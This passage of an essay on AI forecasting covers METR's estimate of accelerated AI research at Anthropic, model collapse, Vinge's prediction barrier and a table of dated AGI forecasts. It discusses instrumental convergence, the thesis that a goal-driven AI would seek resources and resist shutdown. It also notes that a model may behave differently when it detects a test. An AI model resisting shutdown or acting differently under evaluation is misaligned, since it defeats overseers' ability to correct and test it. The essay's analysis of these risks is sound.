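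The best evidence on the overall pace of research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. METR considers it likely that the pace has doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but only for well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On that estimate, Anthropic would have sped up by only about 20 per cent without AI.

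These figures are uncertain. METR's main measure, an index that combines many tests, was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index understated how capable Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the company's later progress look faster. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

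*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it in the next year. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in what models can do. This makes an intelligence explosion driven by software alone more plausible. But Kaplan also called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find better algorithms.

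Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that the company wrote in a public report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report, and the gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of a catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

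Earlier evidence was much weaker. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR (2026) criticised in May for its small sample and how it framed the questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of research speeding up a lot before AI could do all of it. The autumn's figures suggest that this objection was right.

### Training a model on its own output

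Some critics think that self-improvement fails for a more basic reason, which is that language models learn by imitating text. If a company trains a new model only to imitate what the old one writes, the new model can at best match the old one.

In practice the student would be worse, because a finite sample leaves things out. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's answers mentions a rare disease. If the student learns from 1,000 of those answers, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions the disease. The student would then never learn about it, and neither would any later model that learned only from the student's output. Researchers call this loss of knowledge and variety over successive generations "model collapse".

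*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) argues that repetition alone is not enough to improve a system. The system also needs some independent way to tell better from worse. If the same model proposes a change and then judges it, a rising score may only mean that its proposals increasingly match its own judgments.

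Their objection is correct about pure imitation, but leading companies no longer rely on that. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng et al., 2026) surveys many methods that check a model's output before training on it. One method, STaR, has a model write out its reasoning on many problems, then trains it on the useful attempts. In another, Absolute Zero, a model invents problems and a computer runs code to check the answers. The check provides the information that improves the model, so the new model can surpass the old one.

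Zenil and colleagues accept that outside checks change the result, and that today's leading systems are no longer purely statistical language models. Their argument is now most useful for identifying where self-improvement might stall. A computer can check a proof or measure how fast a program runs, but it can't easily check whether a research plan is wise or whether a new safety test measures the right thing. When models designed AI tests for METR, its staff found none of them useful, so human judgement may remain a bottleneck in this part of the work.

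### How to recognise a self-sustaining speed-up

An acceleration like the one METR found could level off or sustain itself. If people still have to do half of the work in a research department, its speed can at most double, however good the AI gets. In a self-sustaining acceleration, each new model would make research faster again.

Better models are not enough to show that this is happening. Liu and colleagues point out that a system can get steadily better at its tasks while its ability to produce further improvements stays the same. Several other measurements would be more informative:

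| Measurement | One-off speed-up | Self-sustaining speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress with the same staff and computing | Rises once, then levels off | Rises again with each new model |
| Extra progress when a newer model does the research | Shrinks towards nothing | Stays large or grows |
| Progress from each experiment | Stays flat or falls | Rises |
| Tasks that only people can do | The same few remain | AI gradually takes them over |

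A company's rate of progress is an imperfect measure of whether AI is speeding up research, because companies also keep buying computers. If a company doubles its progress by running twice as many experiments, the speed-up comes from the extra spending. The time between models is also relevant, and should get shorter if AI is doing more of the work.

METR has recorded one large acceleration, which fits either column. OpenAI's figures for the last row fit a self-sustaining speed-up slightly better, since agents are taking on longer tasks. But there is little sign yet that agents can choose research directions. A second doubling of the pace, without a matching increase in computing, would be much stronger evidence of a self-sustaining speed-up than the first.

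Companies could also test this directly by giving an old model and a new one the same research project, computing budget and human help, and comparing the systems that result. If the new model's advantage grew from one generation to the next, the proportionality thesis would be true of AI research, at least for now. If the advantage kept shrinking, progress would look more like Chalmers's series of 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent.

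Anthropic's 14-day waiting period allows a rougher version of this test, because the company could compare the pace of research before and after it starts using a new model. Two weeks may be too short to see a difference, but the longer wait that Amodei proposes would give a clearer result.

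## Whether forecasting breaks down

If Vinge was right about the prediction barrier, every plan for the period after superhuman AI is guesswork. His 1993 essay describes the barrier more than it argues for it, but the reasoning seems to run like this:

1. Superhuman minds will shape events.
2. To predict a mind's choices, you have to be able to think them through yourself.
3. People cannot do that for a superhuman mind.
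4. So people cannot forecast the world that superhuman minds shape.

### The wall that science fiction writers met

Vinge ran into the problem as a young author. He wanted to follow his early story "Bookworm, Run!" with one about the first human with amplified intelligence, but never wrote it. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, reprints Vinge's account.

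By 1993 Vinge thought science fiction writers in general faced the same problem. They had once set their superhuman civilisations millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable quite soon. Even stories about settling other planets seemed to belong beyond this "opaque wall".

This is weak evidence about forecasting, because a novelist needs much more detail than a forecaster. A novelist writing about a great physicist has to supply the physicist's ideas. In 1942 the American government could reasonably expect its physicists to build an atomic bomb, though no official could have written down their calculations.

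The premise that superhuman minds will shape events is easier to accept, but a superhuman mind affects the future only as far as it has influence over people, machines or money. Chess engines, for example, have been superhuman at chess since the late 1990s and have changed little outside it. Vinge expected superhuman minds to gain that influence because he thought nobody could keep them confined.

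### Predicting the result without the moves

The weakest premise is that forecasting requires you to work out a mind's choices yourself. In his essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky considers what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov plays better chess than an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their moves apart. He would guess either man's next move by looking for the best move he could find, so his guess would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his forecast of the result, which is that Kasparov will win.

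Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. Before you get into the car, you can predict that you will end up at the airport, even though you can't predict any of the turns. You only need to know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the roads.

Arbital makes the point more exact with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. If there are 20 and you have no idea which it will choose, you give each one 5 per cent. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using the probabilities you wrote down. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to have a good chance of beating RandomBlue.

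If RandomBlue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably blundered, whereas an unlikely move from Deep Blue probably means that it has seen something you missed and that you should expect to lose sooner. Knowing that Deep Blue is a strong player trying to win therefore gives you information that no list of probabilities for its next move contains. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, people become surer of the final outcome as a program gets stronger, even as they become less sure of its next move.

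The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defends the premise in *Unpredictability of AI* (2020) by turning the point about Deep Blue into a short proof. Anyone who could predict every decision of a superintelligence would be as intelligent as it is. By definition nobody is, so nobody can predict all its decisions. His claim is about specific actions, which he thinks would remain unpredictable even to someone who knew the system's final goals.

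The proof is sound, but it shows only that some decisions must surprise us. Many could still be obvious. A grandmaster whose queen has just been captured will usually take the capturing piece if it is safe, and any beginner can predict that. People can also predict what a program will do without matching its intelligence, by running a copy of it in the same situation. Developers do this when they test a model before release. However, the test may differ from the real world in ways that matter, and a model may behave differently if it detects a test.

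Yampolskiy's argument is more worrying as a point about safety. Someone could correctly predict that a driver will reach the airport on time, yet miss the most important fact about the journey, which is that the driver will cut across a school playground.

### When nobody knows the goal

In one variant of chess, the first player to lose all their pieces wins. Greater skill makes the result more extreme, but you can't predict whether a brilliant player will crush their opponent or rapidly lose every piece unless you know whether their goal is to win at ordinary chess or at this variant.

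An AI's goal may be hard to discover, because a language model's goals come from its training rather than from instructions written into the program. Past behaviour gives some evidence, but several goals can produce the same behaviour. For example, a driver who has taken every passenger to the airport may want to help them or may want the fare, and an observer can tell which only when a passenger can't pay.

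Even then, people may be able to predict something. Arbital gives the example of explorers who find a giant alien machine and have no idea what it is for. If it contained superconducting cables, they could still guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently, because almost any large project needs energy.

Writers on AI risk use the term instrumental convergence for the thesis that the same means are useful for most goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of it in 2008. Whether a machine's goal is to cure malaria or calculate digits of pi, it will do better with more computers and money, and worse if somebody switches it off. So even without knowing a superintelligence's goal, people might predict that it would seek resources and resist shutdown.

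The thesis has two weaknesses. It describes what would be useful to a machine that pursues a goal persistently, but a machine might not do that, or its goal might need very little. The thesis also leaves most of the future open, since a prediction that the machine will build power stations could come true in a world with excellent hospitals or in one with no people.

Physical limits allow firmer predictions, because they apply to every mind. If nothing travels faster than light, a probe that leaves for the nearest star next year will take more than four years to get there, whoever designed it. But such limits mostly show what can't happen, and they rule out very little that people worry about.

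Vinge would probably reply that chess is a misleading model because its rules are fixed. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, partly agrees. A beginner playing a strong chess program can't imagine every move it might make, but knows it won't knock the board over, because its powers are narrow. A superintelligence that could act anywhere in the world would not be limited in this way, so nobody could list in advance the ways it might reach its goal.

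Vinge might add that superhuman minds may not have stable goals. In 1998 he pointed to computer systems whose parts run on many machines and constantly start, stop and merge. He thought that if parts as capable as people did the same, it would be hard to say what counted as one self. That would make it harder to tell whose goals matter. But companies also replace their staff, split and merge, and outsiders can still predict that they will try to make money.

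### The 1998 debate

Hanson organised the most thorough early discussion of Vinge's claim. He writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited Good, Minsky, Moravec and many others, and that the discussion ended with two weeks of open argument on the Extropians' email list in September 1998. Vinge had expected people to doubt that human-level AI was possible, but found that most of his critics objected instead to the claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

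The programmer Hal Finney (1998) examined the popular comparison in which a superhuman mind is to us as we are to insects. He pointed out that insects have a crude working model of people, even if they don't understand anything. Butterflies treat a person as a large animal to avoid, which is often correct. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived by living with us. By analogy, people might predict some simple things about superhuman minds while missing nearly everything about their inner lives.

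The example is less comforting than Finney suggested. A butterfly's model of large animals is no help when a farmer sprays a field with insecticide or ploughs up a meadow. People affect butterflies most through actions like these, which they take for reasons unrelated to butterflies.

Hanson thought that people differ in kind from animals in their ability to understand minds more advanced than their own. As Vinge summarised his view, any creature with a human level of thought could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. On this view, goldfish don't understand people because they can't handle abstract ideas at all. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this, only an intuition. He had even come to find a less extreme possibility more plausible, that the conscious part of a superhuman mind would be about as clever as a person but have extraordinarily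 good intuition.

Hanson also had tools that work without insight into minds, such as selection and economics. If many minds compete and copy themselves, those that copy themselves most successfully will become most common, whatever they think about. If a firm can make an extra worker for the price of a machine, competition should push wages towards that price. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* gives Hanson's forecast, based on this economic reasoning, of billions of tiny machine workers packed into skyscrapers.

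In a comment that Hanson quotes, Vinge praised that article for its "spectacular insights" but thought that weirdness "necessarily leaks" into the later part. He had a point, because both tools assume that many minds compete. If one system controlled everything, it would have no rivals, and supply and demand would be of little use in predicting what it did.

By the end, Vinge was claiming only that superhuman intelligence might be just a few years of further progress away, and that it would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson found it hard to object to the second claim and concluded that the real disagreement was about speed. Most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might become very hard to imagine over a billion years, but Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman machine.

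Hanson wanted an argument for that speed and didn't think Vinge had given one. His own estimate, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), was much slower. He used historical investment trends to suggest that a period of very fast growth might begin in about 150 years.

The milder claim is that forecasts of the period after superhuman AI will be worse than ordinary forecasts, which are already not very good. This is much easier to defend than the claim that the period cannot be forecast at all.

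### Three ways of not knowing

Some things are impossible in principle to predict, however intelligent the forecaster. AI Impacts calculates that in a simplified game of pinball, any uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold at each bounce. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown about 240 million times, to a couple of centimetres, and the ball could be almost anywhere, so no mind could predict the thirteenth bounce. Weather forecasts are limited in the same way.

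Other things are unknown now but can be learned later. Nobody knows whether AI research can speed up several times over without more computers, but in five years people may know from experience. A forecast for 2040 made in 2035 will rest on evidence that nobody has yet, even if superhuman minds arrive between those two years.

A separate question is how far ahead people living at the time will be able to see. Suppose people can usually foresee the changes that 20 years of progress would bring at the pace of the year 2000. If progress becomes twice as fast, they can see only ten years ahead. At ten times the pace they can see two years ahead, and at a hundred times, about ten weeks. That distance would shrink gradually and never reach zero, so there would be no particular day when forecasting became impossible.

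Michael Lorrey argued on the same email list that the singularity is a horizon nobody ever reaches, since people who improve their own minds will be able to forecast further ahead as they advance. Vinge agreed that a person who became superhuman would see it that way. But he expected a change as large as the one from chimpanzee to human, and doubted that the improved person would be the same person. He wrote that a child grows from an embryo, but it would be odd to describe the child as an embryo that has simply learned more.

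Altman's remarks in December 2026 fit the idea that forecasting gets gradually harder better than the idea that it becomes impossible at some point. He said that as models get much smarter than people, it is "hard to have a strong intuition" about what they will be able to do and how quickly. He could not tell whether they would do the equivalent of a hundred years of work, a thousand years or something else. But according to Sanders, he didn't think the difficulty had to last, because he expects people to get smarter too.

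Lorrey and Altman both describe people who keep up. Anyone who can't or won't improve their mind, or can't afford to, might find the world steadily harder to follow. They could still consult AI systems they trusted, as patients now rely on doctors whose reasoning they can't check. The quality of their forecasts would then depend on how well they judged which systems to trust.

### Promises and warnings

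If nobody can predict anything about the world after superhuman AI, neither optimistic nor pessimistic forecasts have any basis. Altman made optimistic forecasts in the same interview in which he found it hard to judge what coming models could do. He said that people looking back in 20 or 30 years "will not believe how bad we have it", and he expected the common cold to disappear and society to get far richer.

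Confident warnings fail for the same reason. Yudkowsky's prediction that superintelligence would kill everyone is a forecast of what superhuman minds would do, and he can make it because he rejects the idea that an opaque wall hides the future. Vinge was less consistent, since he accepted the wall but his essay lists extinction among the possible results and adds that it may not be the most frightening one. He told his critics in 1998 that he liked to speculate about superhuman minds although he probably had no business doing so. He also thought such speculation could be "a matter of life and death" if the transition was slow enough for people to influence it.

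Even if we could predict nothing about a world with superintelligence, the choice between building it and waiting would not be evenly balanced. We know roughly what the present world is like, and anyone who values it has some reason not to exchange it for something completely unknown. A person with a fatal disease might reasonably prefer the exchange.

People who promise cures from superintelligence and people who warn of extinction both base their forecasts on views about what goals the machines will have and whether people will be able to correct them. They disagree about these questions, which are hard but which researchers can study now.

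### Dated forecasts of superhuman AI

Predicted dates for superhuman AI show how well forecasters do before any barrier to forecasting could exist. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives the most careful recent estimates. It asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Their dates assume that AI reaches this milestone this century.

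Two of DeepMind's founders expect AGI much sooner. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reports that Hassabis expects it within two to three years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has suggested testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could discover general relativity. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports that Legg provisionally gives a 65% chance of reaching minimal AGI, a less demanding milestone, before 2028.

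| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine more likely than not by 2000 | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Singularity by 2021 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029, singularity in 2045 | Open |
| Experts, spring 2026 | AI better than top professionals in 2050 (median) | Open |
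| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same milestone in 2047 (median) | Open |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI in 2028 or 2029 | Open |
| Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" before 2028, 65% likely | Open |

Both forecasts were wrong, but Good's was less so. He said only "more probable than not", and a careful forecaster who says that will be wrong almost half the time. Yudkowsky was much more confident. In the 1998 email discussion, he wrote that with a Manhattan Project's worth of help and enough computing power to match a brain, he could build a superhuman scientist within five years. He expected the singularity to follow between an hour and a year later.

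*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a forum post, argues that Yudkowsky made dramatic and overconfident predictions at each stage of his career, including an early one that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within a decade. Its author acknowledges choosing the examples without a systematic search. One critic replied that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. Both views can be correct, because someone can be right about which questions matter and still be too confident in their answers.

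Vinge's predicted date for the singularity has not yet passed, but one of his lesser-known forecasts was very good. In 1998 he said that the way programmers built software would show whether the singularity was coming. If they kept designing it line by line, he expected large systems to keep failing and progress to stall. If they turned to less predictable, more biological methods, he thought the singularity was probably on its way, and that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in animal terms. Fourteen years later, in 2012, a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and most of the field soon adopted the method.

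Forecasts of hardware have also done better than forecasts of machine intelligence. In 1992, most participants at a workshop that Vinge describes agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common estimate, a supercomputer matched it in 2008. Human-level AI did not follow, because nobody yet knew how to build it with that hardware.

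In 2010 Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 86 per cent, but some independent estimates are much lower, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025, not Amodei's essay of the same name). Volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong judged only 42 per cent of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 to be true or mostly true. The scores depend heavily on how the predictions are marked. For example, a prediction that people will commonly talk to their computers could count as right or wrong in 2009, depending on what "commonly" means.

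### What surveys of experts can tell us

Combining many people's forecasts should cancel out some individual errors, but only if the errors differ. In their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala found that expert predictions of human-level AI strongly contradicted one another. Many put it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. The Forecasting Research Institute's medians, 21 and 24 years ahead, fall in that range. This may be coincidence, but 20 years is also a convenient forecast, because it is soon enough to interest people and far enough away that the forecaster won't soon be proved wrong.

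The paper's most quoted finding was that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced this finding to a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The paper therefore doesn't show whether experts know anything special about timing. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five famous cases, found experts generally overconfident, and recommended explicit models over expert judgement.

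Katja Grace has also led the largest surveys of AI researchers, and their answers depend heavily on the wording. In 2023 the typical respondent gave an even chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The corresponding date for every occupation was 2116, 69 years later, even though an occupation is just a collection of tasks. The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

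Few surveys ask about superintelligence. Thorstad notes that the median respondent to Grace's 2016 survey gave a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of human-level AI. Most respondents therefore considered a very fast intelligence explosion unlikely, but not unlikely enough to ignore.

Hassabis and Legg know things about unreleased systems that most survey respondents don't, but they also help run a company that gains from excitement about AI. But in 2011, when hardly anyone was excited about AI, Legg was already giving dates around 2028. The panel's dates are later partly because its milestone is harder to reach. One hard-to-automate occupation would be enough to delay it. The panel also answered in April and May, before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis.

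### Where forecasters guessed too low and too high

Narrower forecasts are easier to check, and there have been large errors in both directions:

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 2014: the Go programmer Rémi Coulom guesses ten years until a program beats a top professional on equal terms | It took two years |
| 2021: professional forecasters expect AI to score 12.7% on a test of competition mathematics by June 2022 | It scored 50.3% |
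| 2022: superforecasters give a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | AI did it in July 2025 |
| 1965: Herbert Simon expects machines to do any work a person can do within 20 years | They could not |
| 2016: Geoffrey Hinton says hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI will be better within five years | Hospitals still train and employ them |
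| 2019: Elon Musk promises over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | There were none from his company |

Extrapolating a trend can also produce an underestimate. If the best models' time horizon had kept doubling every seven months after March 2025, it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. METR's latest figure is up to 27 hours, though it comes from a harder set of tasks.

The forecasts that underestimated AI progress all concern games or tests in which a computer or an examiner can check the answer, while those that overestimated it concern whole jobs or self-driving cars on real streets. These examples are not a representative sample, but the difference is what one would expect if training works best on checkable tasks. It suggests that forecasters should be most careful when they use a test score to predict when AI will replace a profession.

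Broad measures of performance have been easier to forecast than particular abilities. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it accurately forecast how well the model would predict text, using smaller models that needed at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But the forecast did not show what the model would be able to do for its users, and some abilities came as a surprise. On one reasoning test, models had been getting worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.
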